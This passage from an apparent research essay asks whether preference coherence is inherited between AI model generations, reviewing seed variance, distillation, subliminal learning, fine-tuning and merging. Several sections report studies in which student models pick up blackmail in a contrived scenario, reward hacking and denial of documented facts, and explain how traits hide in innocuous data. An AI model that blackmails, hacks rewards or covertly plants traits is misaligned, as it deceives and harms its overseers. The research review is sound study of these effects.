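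Other comparisons of successive releases also find substantial change. *The Moving Target* audited three generations each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what sampling noise would produce. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced moral values across released versions of 14 models, and complains that none of the studies of this kind he reviewed reports the smallest change it could have detected. Change alone also doesn't reveal heritability, because a family could change a lot and still keep its place relative to the others.

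### When only the random seed changes

A model and its successor would differ somewhat even if the developer changed nothing, because pretraining starts from random weights and uses the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each, using the same English text and settings. The models are tiny by current standards (14 million to 410 million weights).

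Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same for every seed, except in two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, which had also suffered sudden jumps in error during training. But models trained from different seeds often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On a question with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, that corresponds to the same answer roughly 62% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to unreliable benchmarks.

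Earlier studies trained other designs with several seeds, including 25 copies of BERT (an older language model that fills in missing words), ten of GPT-2, and ten models with 7 billion weights each. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found small random differences sometimes change the outcome considerably.

Seed luck sets an upper limit on heritability. Suppose a model's score is the level its recipe produces plus a deviation due to the seed. A successor that inherits the recipe perfectly still draws a new seed, so the slope of offspring on parents cannot exceed

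Var(recipe) / (Var(recipe) + Var(seed))

If the two variances are equal, perfect copying of the recipe gives a heritability of 0.5. Seed luck lowers heritability much as measurement noise does, but it produces real differences between models, which customers would notice and might reward. Those rewards would not carry the differences into the next model, because it starts afresh.

Models retrained from scratch with the same recipe probably resemble each other more in how coherent their preferences are than in what they prefer. Overall coherence is like average accuracy, which the recipe nearly fixes, while a preference between two outcomes is like a single answer, which can change with the random seed. This is only an analogy, because Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure preferences and their models had no post-training.

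### Inheritance or a common cause

If successors did resemble their predecessors in coherence, a predecessor's coherence may have affected its successor's, so that a different predecessor would have led to a different successor. Alternatively, something outside both models, such as the same data, the same methods or rising capability, may have produced coherence in each.

Brand preferences are a well-documented case of a shared cause. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories, and models from every major developer made the shift. A new model that picks Brooks therefore agrees with its predecessor and with nearly every other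 developer's models. In one clear exception, Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

Parikh looked for the source of this taste for certain brands in three open training pipelines, all from one laboratory. Some of it came from web text. After pretraining alone, one model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, but most often completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome. Most of the change came in preference training, where developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. This raised the probability of the favoured brands by 11 to 24 percentage points, though the training pairs contained almost no brand comparisons.

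The likeliest explanation, in Parikh's view, is the AI judges that decide which answer is better. In the pipeline that used GPT-4o as its judge, training moved the model's picks towards GPT-4o's own recommendations by 8 points, with an interval of 2 to 14. If many developers use similar judges, each new generation will acquire similar tastes without learning them from its predecessor. (Where the judge is an earlier model, though, it is itself a parent of sorts.)

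Shared causes can also make models from the same company resemble each other. Suppose each developer has a typical level of coherence, maintained by its staff, data and methods, and each of its models scores that level plus luck. Parents and offspring will then be correlated, with a slope equal to the share of the variance that comes from differences between developers. The slope could be 0.6 even if no model influenced its successor. Selection could still raise average coherence by giving developers with high levels more of the market, and so more of the later models. But it couldn't preserve the extra coherence of a model that scored above its developer's typical level.

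Comparing models with their grandparents helps to distinguish inheritance from a constant developer level. If each model passes on a fraction b of its deviation, and nothing else links the generations, the slope on grandparents is b², or 0.36 when b is 0.6, because a grandparent's deviation reaches the grandchild only through the parent. If each developer has a constant level, the slope on grandparents is the same as the slope on parents, 0.6, because a model has as much in common with its grandparent as with its parent. A company whose methods change gradually would produce a slope in between, so the test cannot completely separate the two explanations.

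Scholars of human culture have had the same dispute. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people seldom copy ideas the way genes are copied. They reconstruct them from what they see and hear, and their reconstructions drift towards forms that minds find natural, which he called attractors. A listener who hears a folk tale in which the rescuers forget the grandmother may well have them save her when retelling it. On this account, the tale stays stable for generations because people repair it in the same way, so its stability is not evidence of faithful copying.

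For AI models the attractor might be expected-value calculation, which OpenAI's three sizes of model reached from different starting points. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe something similar for moral and social values. They asked 106 models survey-style questions and found that the models' answers clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that models differ more from one another, and from people, as they become more capable. Both results can be right, because models may be close together compared with people and still be growing more different from one another. Only the differences among models matter for selection, even if they are small compared with the differences among people.

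If there is a single attractor and each successor moves nine-tenths of the way from its parent's score to that attractor, the slope of successor scores on parent scores is 0.1, and competition between models has almost no effect.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to this criticism in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They built mathematical models that assumed, for the sake of argument, that people copy inaccurately and that attractors are strong. If there are several strong attractors, every idea soon ends up at one of them, and the attractors behave like distinct types that are copied faithfully. Weak selection then determines which type becomes common. In another model, individuals copy very badly but the population as a whole preserves its traditions. They concluded that inaccurate copying does not by itself prevent selection from shaping a culture.

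Their reply fits AI development if different training recipes lead to different levels of coherence. Suppose one recipe always produces models that score near 0.60 and another always produces models near 0.80, whatever the seed or the previous model. If the second recipe's share of new models rises from 50% to 60%, average coherence rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and it could eventually reach 0.80. Going higher would take a new recipe, because selection among these attractors can only spread the best level available, not build coherence up by small steps.

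### The regression that would settle it

No one appears to have published a parent–offspring regression for coherence. It would be the most direct test of whether a newly pretrained model inherits the trait, and most of the tools exist. A good version would go roughly like this:

1. List the pairs before seeing any scores. Each offspring should be a newly pretrained model, with the previous model of the same size from the same developer as its parent.
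2. Use a test on which models differ widely, such as the ladders of graded outcomes on which many models fail, and test both generations with reasoning on and with it off.
3. Give the two generations different questions, and test every model twice to estimate the noise.
4. Plot offspring against parents and take the slope.
5. Repeat the calculation with a rival's model in place of the parent, and again with the grandparent.

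Step 5 matters most. A slope that is just as high for rivals' models would suggest a cause common to the industry, while one that is just as high for grandparent models would suggest a cause common to the company. Comparing about equally capable models would also help, since coherence on some tests rises with capability.

According to *The unpaved road towards efficient selective breeding in insects* (2024), this design requires parents and offspring to grow up in nearly identical conditions, and it assumes that parents affect their young only through their genes, which is often false. AI developers break the requirement by deliberately changing the training process with every generation. Models from the same company may also resemble each other because of their shared environment, as animals raised in one nest may. Animal breeders can address this by having unrelated mothers raise some of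 the young. In an equivalent experiment, researchers would train several models on one recipe with different random seeds, pick the most and least coherent, and have each write training data for new models that were otherwise identical. Any consistent difference between the two groups of offspring would have to come from the parents. The models would probably need to be much larger than those in *PolyPythias* to have preferences worth testing.

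The method works on artificial lineages. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) calculated heritability in simulated robots from the slope relating each offspring's traits to the average of its parents' traits. One way of encoding the robots' designs gave higher heritability than another for every trait. Heritability there depended on the copying system as much as on the trait, so there may be no single figure for all AI developers.

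Researchers can also study inheritance when they are unsure which models descend from which. Linguists have the same problem with the family trees of languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) measured how well a feature of related languages fits their family tree, using a statistic that is about 1 if the feature drifted at random along the branches and near 0 if it is scattered independently of them. The study repeated the calculation on 1,000 likely trees. Someone studying AI models could repeat it on 1,000 plausible lists of the models' parents.

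A parent model may change before anyone tests it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved over seven weeks under an unchanged version name, while another stayed the same to three decimals. The cause was somewhere in how the company served the model, and the company had not announced any change. For some Claude models, identical prompts repeated two to four weeks apart gave 97.5% to 98.8% agreement. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that its balance of helpful to harmful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testing both generations in the same week would reduce this problem, and models with public weights avoid most of it.

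The main obstacle is the small number of parent-offspring pairs. If the true slope were 0.3 and offspring varied about as much as parents, a study would need about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the slope from zero, but the four open families in *The Moving Target* provide only eight.

The nearest substitute is a measure of cooperation. Pairing each model in the earlier table with its successor gives ten pairs, and regressing the successors' cooperation on their predecessors' gives a slope of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.4. The large and small models were given different tests, and allowing each test its own average lowers the slope to 0.40. Leaving out Anthropic's two pairs instead lowers it from 0.60 to 0.11.

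Comparing distances gives the same impression. The ten successors were on average 19 points from their own predecessors and 29 from other companies', which suggests some inheritance. For OpenAI and Google alone, the figures are 23 and 20, so their new models were no closer to their own company's last model than to the other company's. Only three model lines cover three releases, which is too few to compare models with their grandparents.

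Cooperation may be a poor guide to coherence, and the pairs mix new generations with point releases, which should inherit more. Still, a range of 0.1 to 0.4 gives a rough sense of scale. If the selection differential stayed at half a standard deviation and the training method didn't change, the total gain from selection would be at most 0.06 to 0.33 standard deviations.

Two kinds of coherence may also behave differently. Avoiding cycles on simple choices seems to resemble coordination or the token gamble, where capable models arrive at the same result regardless of their predecessors. But no calculation settles how to rank unlike things, such as privacy and speed, so models may continue to differ in how consistently they do it, as they do in cooperation. Selection would then have more variation to act on in this second kind of coherence, provided that developers pass it on from one model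 to the next. The regression would test whether they do.

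## Inheritance through distillation

A newly pretrained model does not inherit its predecessor's weights, but it can train on text the predecessor wrote. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If coherence passes between models that share no weights, distillation is the most likely route, and researchers have measured how well it transfers several other traits.

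### How developers use one model to train another

A developer that can run the teacher can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. A developer without that access trains the student on the teacher's finished text, just as it would on human writing. The probabilities carry more information because they also cover likely tokens that the teacher didn't output, but outsiders can usually collect only text.

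Developers have long used distillation to shrink models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google trained Gemma 3 on a larger model's outputs, and Alibaba reported that distilling its small Qwen3 models took roughly a tenth as much computing time as reinforcement learning.

Many developers now also use distillation to combine skills, because a model tends to lose some of what it learned in one stage of reinforcement learning during the next. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each subject and then trained a single student to learn from all of them. The student writes the answers and the experts grade every token. NVIDIA used more than ten experts for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These experts are usually the same size as the student and come from the same pretrained network, so this practice combines models within a generation rather than connecting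 a model to its successor.

An older model can pass traits to a newer one by writing the examples of good answers that the newer model learns from in supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. If the coherence of Gemini's preferences has the same origin, the model that writes the examples could strongly influence it.

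The teacher can also belong to another developer. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's reasoning. All of these teachers have public weights. If a model is closed, rivals can collect only what the product displays. Customers of Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, however, can train a smaller model on a larger one's raw reasoning as well as its answers.

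### Traits that pass through ordinary answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that comes close to a parent–offspring comparison. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, collected answers from several models, and trained a separate copy of the pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on each model's answers. They then measured how often each student doubted that the year was 2026, how often it resorted to blackmail in a contrived office scenario, and how much negative emotion it expressed when someone kept telling it it was wrong.

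Students that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and blackmailed. Those that learned from Olmo's original answers, or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, largely did not. The students' scores tracked their teachers' on both traits, but students doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teachers did. The students' negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher. So even with the student model, prompts and training method held fixed, heritability was clearly positive for date doubt and blackmail and near zero for negative emotion, and transmission bias ran in opposite directions for the first two.

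The teacher's share of the examples also matters. When the researchers mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random, doubts about the date increased smoothly with Gemini's share, while fewer Gemini examples were enough to transfer blackmail. A predecessor that writes a tenth of its successor's examples might pass on little of one trait and a good deal of another.

Conmy (2026) tested the same idea with public models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, using 20,000 prompts and students from different model families than their teachers. The last column of the table shows the student's change divided by the original gap between student and teacher.

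| Trait and teacher | Student | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | 5% | 26% | about 100% | 0.22 |
| Blackmail, Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B (pretrained only) | 0–1% | 0–1% | about 100% | 0 |
| Denying documented facts about China, Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 35% | 44% | 0.79 |

If a student closed the same share of the gap regardless of its teacher, that share would be the heritability. With a fixed training method and a selection differential of half a standard deviation, the total gain could then never exceed 0.14 standard deviations at a heritability of 0.22, but could reach 1.9 at 0.79. Real students would probably inherit less from any one predecessor, because a single teacher wrote all the answers in these runs.

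Developers can't easily remove an inherited trait by deleting examples of it. A classifier flagged only four of Conmy's 20,000 examples as sensitive, and after he dropped them, his Llama student still denied 35% of the facts. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model cut the rate to about 5%. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise found that deleting the prompts whose answers mentioned dates made little difference, but replacing those answers with Olmo's removed the trait.

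Incoherent preferences would be even harder to filter out than denials of documented facts. A denial is visible in a single answer, but a preference cycle involves three choices and a reversal involves two wordings of the same question, so a filter that checks one example at a time would miss both.

### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass through text that seems to have no connection with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal learning* (2025), and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The standard experiment goes like this:

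1. The researchers give a teacher a system prompt that says it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same network as the teacher and never receives the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

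The student often named owls much more than before training. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, less consistent in the open model Qwen2.5 7B, and almost absent when Qwen trained on numbers from GPT-4o.

Cloud and colleagues explain the need for a shared starting point with a theorem about small training steps. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one step to θ₀ + εΔ. Here Δ is the direction that most quickly reduces some error, such as failing to name owls, and ε is a small number. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about

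εJΔ

where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. To bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, the student takes a step proportional to Jᵀ(εJΔ). The overlap between that step and the teacher's is

Δ · Jᵀ(εJΔ) = ε|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and to a first approximation its error at naming owls doesn't rise. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, so the expression would no longer be a square and the overlap could be positive or negative.

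The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be tiny. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only the teacher's instructions did. To explain that case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the network's internal activity, and that the student's training reproduces that vector.

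#### Is it an artifact?

Most of the open-model experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for cats transferred from teacher to student best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less well at lower and higher ranks, and neither transferred when all of the student's weights were trained.

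The system prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student, under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. At rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the rise and fall in transmission with rank came from using the same learning rate, the size of each training step, at every rank. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Training all the weights also transmitted the preference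 strongly when the student saw 500,000 different lists, but at high ranks, 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists did not have the same effect as the extra data. Feng and colleagues suspect that liking cats is a simple change that fits the whole dataset, and that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists instead.

LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, but Nief and colleagues are right that subliminal learning is fragile. The same data can have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on choices developers make for other reasons. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) attributes the difference to the student's training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the system prompt that would best account for a teacher's numbers, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.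 Their method could identify the trait even in datasets that had failed to change a student.

#### Different base models

Ordinary prose can pass a preference between models with different starting weights, though number lists rarely do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained student models on a Gemma 3 teacher's brief answers to everyday instructions, after removing the answers that revealed the teacher's liking for a person or religion. Three students from other base models then named the teacher's favourite in 6% to 96% of their answers, depending on the student and the favourite, while students of a neutral teacher never did.

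Later researchers cited by Feng and colleagues attribute this to faint clues in the wording, which people and language models can often spot. For example, a fondness for Britain might show up as a liking for rainy weather. If this explanation is right, the student learns from the meaning of the text and doesn't need to share a starting point with its teacher.

Preferences hidden in numbers would therefore pass mostly between models built on the same pretrained network, which usually inherit preferences through copied weights anyway. A newly pretrained successor would have to learn coherent preferences from its predecessor's ordinary prose.

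### One preference or a whole ranking

A student model can come to like owls more without its other preferences becoming more consistent. Suppose training makes a student prefer one outcome to all the others on the list of 500 that Mazeika and colleagues used. Only 0.6% of the possible triples contain that outcome. If the student's preferences formed cycles in 10% of all triples, and every triple containing the favourite became consistent, the rate would fall only to 9.94%.

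To pass on coherence through content, a teacher would have to transmit many preferences at once and in the right order. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it would. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals, 30 of each, and measured how much each student's probability of naming each item grew. The students had the same starting weights as their teachers. In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it was often closely related to that favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald".

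The favourite still gained the most in about a quarter of the evaluations, against one in 30 if the gains had been random, so the students learned something specific. But they learned the general kind of item better than the exact item. The ladder test depends on comparisons between similar items, such as a reef's partial recovery and its full recovery. A student could acquire its teacher's concern for reefs and still rank these outcomes according to its own pretraining.

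Zhao and Zhong also found that teachers with similar favourites tended to change the numbers in similar ways. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) stresses that even closely related prompts, such as one about tigers and one about lions, need not produce similar data.

The case that coherence itself could pass directly from teacher to student is stronger. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues holds whatever kind of error the teacher was trained to reduce. If a developer fine-tuned one copy of a model to make more consistent choices, and a second copy was trained to imitate the first, the second would also become more consistent, or at least no less so, provided the training steps were small enough. But the theorem covers only models with the same starting weights, so it can't explain inheritance between generations.

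*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that student models can pick up more than isolated tastes. They improved at counting letters, acquired a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment, and learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. The last result is the most relevant to coherence, because predicting another network means learning one rule that covers many inputs, much as a utility function covers many outcomes. The effect depended on the details of the set-up, and a rule that gives right answers is easier to learn from examples than a teacher's ranking of different kinds of things. Still, the result is evidence that distillation can pass on more than simple preferences.

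Developers could also transmit coherence on purpose. The software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model by adding a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's instructions, then teaching the same model to act that way without the hint. If an instruction or written reasoning made a model's choices more consistent, this method might make the improvement permanent. Google DeepMind researchers similarly conclude from their experiments that once a developer has trained a behaviour into one model, perhaps by reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models.

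### Could students be more coherent than their teachers?

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than their teachers. They cite GPT-5.4 mini, which beat the full GPT-5.4 on the ladders, but GPT-5.4 nano, the other small model, did not. The comparison also doesn't establish that the full model was the small models' teacher, or that distillation rather than some other part of training caused the difference. The conjecture is still worth examining, because a student can exceed its teacher, as Google DeepMind's students did on blackmail.

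Distillation could lower a model's cycle rate by making it more decisive, without improving its ranking. A teacher that follows a stable ranking in 80% of comparisons forms cycles in 16% of triples, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities keeps that rate. But if the developer asks the teacher each question many times and trains the student on the most common answer, the student might follow the ranking 99% of the time and form cycles in 1% of triples.

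This probably doesn't account for GPT-5.4 mini's lead. Ajayi and colleagues set the randomness of the answers to zero, so each model already gave its most likely answer, and making that answer more likely would not change it. The lead may instead come from, for example, a more orderly ranking or less sensitivity to differences between rungs.

Distillation from several teachers could have the opposite effect. Take the three rankings that produced a cycle under majority voting (A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B), and suppose a student learns equally from a teacher with each. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. If it answers each question independently, it will form a cycle with probability

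(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3

which is worse than the 1/4 it would get by answering at random, even though none of its teachers ever forms a cycle. Training it on the most common answer would make matters worse still, because it would then form this cycle every time. Real teams of expert teachers conflict less than this, since each covers its own subject and most come from the same pretrained network. Any conflicts would appear where subjects meet, for example when an agent has to weigh the quality of its code against a customer's privacy.

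Either effect could be large enough to hide whatever the student inherits, so a direct test needs to separate them. Researchers could take a model that scores much higher on the ladders with reasoning on and have it teach the same model with reasoning off. As a control, they could train another copy on the model's own answers without reasoning, which would show how much distillation changes coherence by itself.

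Researchers would then need to measure, on outcomes that never appeared in training, how closely each student's ranking matches the teacher's and how well its choices fit any single ranking. A gain in the first measure alone would mean that the student had inherited only the content of the teacher's preferences, not their coherence. Repeating the experiment with a student from a different pretrained network would show whether the gain could carry over to a new generation of models. A null result from 10,000 examples would be inconclusive, because Feng and colleagues found almost no transfer at that scale in students that learned readily from 500,000.

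## Inheritance through fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of a model's weights, and merging computes new weights directly from those of existing models. Both should therefore preserve traits more faithfully than distillation does, unless further training overwrites them.

### Reward models with different ancestors

A reward model predicts human ratings for use in reinforcement learning. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. If fine-tuning replaced the original model's preferences, reward models trained on the same pairs would have the same preferences whichever language model they started from.

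*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models' value biases depend on the pretrained model they were built on. The researchers had ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the rest on Meta's Llama 3, score one-word answers to 54 questions. Half asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. The answers came from psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". When asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

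The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split before any post-training. In all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), the Llama model was relatively more likely to produce "Freedom" and the Gemma model "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

To see how the leanings change in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings. One set of runs used all of the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset. Another used between 13,000 and 106,000 of the roughly 850,000 in Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as each model moved towards the other. Gemma's descendant raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while Llama's came to favour "families"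 over "accuracy". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed.

More training data reduced the differences between reward models, whichever dataset it came from. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma descendants. A reward model made from Alibaba's Qwen favored relationship words even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others at that scale. Two outside reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

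Christian and colleagues did not estimate heritability, and two or three parents are too few for a useful slope. But the experiments suggest that a trait's heritability isn't fixed, because it falls as developers add post-training data and in some cases levels off above zero. The experiments also measured which things the models value, and a model could favour love or freedom with equal consistency.

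### What a shared ancestor fixes

Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, makes a broader claim about descent. He founded a Brazilian company that develops language models, and he argues that countries which fine-tune a foreign model and call it their own still depend on its pretrained ancestor for five things:

- what the model knows, since fine-tuning mostly teaches format;
- its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens;
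- its associations, cultural defaults and opinions;
- the data it memorised, along with any backdoors (hidden triggers that someone planted in pretraining);
- its licence.

Câmara measured only one trait, the tokenizer, and relied on earlier work for the others. He counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The Amharic version takes ten times as many tokens as the English one under an old tokenizer and 6.8 times as many under the newest commercial one he tested. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, so this trait has a heritability close to 1. The other traits are inherited less reliably. Even the licence, which legally binds derivatives, changed in about 15% of the inheritances that Laufer and colleagues traced among open models.

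Coherence belongs with the associations and opinions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate. This is incoherent because the two descriptions mean the same thing, though some of the other biases, such as stereotyping, are not forms of incoherence. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's usual instruction dataset, with three random seeds.

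The fine-tuned models' biases clustered more by pretrained ancestor than by dataset. On a clustering score that is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, grouping by ancestor scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by other people showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

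The ancestor does matter more than the dataset, but 0.104 is a low score. The average distance between two models' sets of bias scores was 1.18 if they shared an ancestor and 1.33 if they did not. The squares of these distances suggest that the ancestor accounts for about a fifth of the variance, against 7% for the dataset. The rest includes large amounts of random variation between seeds and measurement noise. Even averaged over three seeds, the bias scores had a correlation of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with those of the original fine-tuned models.

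The inherited difference also barely showed in the parents before fine-tuning. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible, scored 0.04 in pretrained OLMo and −0.03 in pretrained T5. After fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50, and most models kept the sign of their ancestor's line (negative for OLMo, positive for T5) even when they were trained on the other model's dataset. A regression of offspring on pretrained parents would have found almost no difference between the parents, although the ancestor clearly mattered.

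### Fine-tuning can also teach coherence

Buchanan and Foster tested the coherence of Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning it towards a utility function for investments. The function equals the expected return minus β times the average squared return, so a higher β means more aversion to risk. Training pushed the model's odds of picking each investment towards the odds the function implied. One copy learned a β near zero and the other a β of 0.0045. The table gives their scores on choices not used in training. A perfect score is 1.

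| Test | Parent | Offspring, β near 0 | Offspring, β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles among three investments | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Odds unchanged by adding a plainly worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Two identical options treated alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

Both offspring lost most of the parent's tendency to favour an option for its position, which is an example of transmission bias. On the other two tests, the offspring differed from each other more than the β-near-zero copy differed from the parent. With only one training run per target, that could be chance, or some preferences may be harder for a model to apply consistently than others.

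The comparison covers only single-token choices between investments. Still, it shows that adding a few terms to a training objective can change a model's coherence by more than many of the differences in coherence between developers' models. This is evidence against the idea that a model built from another's weights must inherit its coherence.

### What this means for point releases

How much a point release inherits from the previous one depends on where the developer starts training. If each release starts from the same pretrained network, any extra coherence that the previous release gained in post-training is lost, and only the network's contribution carries over. The slope from regressing one release on the previous one is then the share of variance that the network accounts for, which is about a fifth for the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured. Continuing to train the previous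 release should preserve more, though no one seems to have measured how much more for coherence.

At a heritability of 0.2, a selection differential of half a standard deviation would raise the average of the next round of releases by 0.1 standard deviations. Further rounds could add to this by favouring the better networks, but they could not raise the inherited part above that of the best network in use. This inheritance ends when a developer pretrains a new network.

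### How merging works

Merging lets one offspring have several parents. Suppose a certain weight is 2.0 in a pretrained model, 2.4 in a version fine-tuned for programming, and 1.9 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics. The simplest merge averages the two fine-tuned versions, which gives 2.15. The general formula is

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the full sets of weights and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the first parent's share.

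The other common method uses *task vectors*. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, so for this weight it is +0.4 for programming and −0.1 for mathematics. Adding both in full to the pretrained weight gives 2.3. People also subtract task vectors to remove a behaviour. Subtracting the programming vector from the pretrained weight gives 1.6, and doing this across the model should make it worse at programming.

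When models are merged, changes from different parents can interfere with each other. The TIES method discards the smallest changes, determines whether the total increase or the total decrease is larger for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Merging normally requires models with a common ancestor, for reasons reviewed in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). A network's internal units have no natural order, so one network might detect dates with its first unit and names with its second, while another does the reverse. The two networks compute the same thing, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond weakly to both dates and names. A network with L layers of n units has (n!)^L equivalent orderings, and two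 networks trained from different random weights will almost never share one. Fine-tuned versions of one model keep its ordering.

They also stay close together. If K measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, then the merged model's error exceeds the average of its parents' errors by at most

(K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so the limit is tight for siblings and useless for strangers. Researchers can sometimes match up the units of independently trained networks before averaging them, but merging in practice relies on shared ancestry. It can therefore spread a trait among the descendants of one pretrained model, but it is not an ordinary route from one model generation to the next.

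### Evolutionary search over merges

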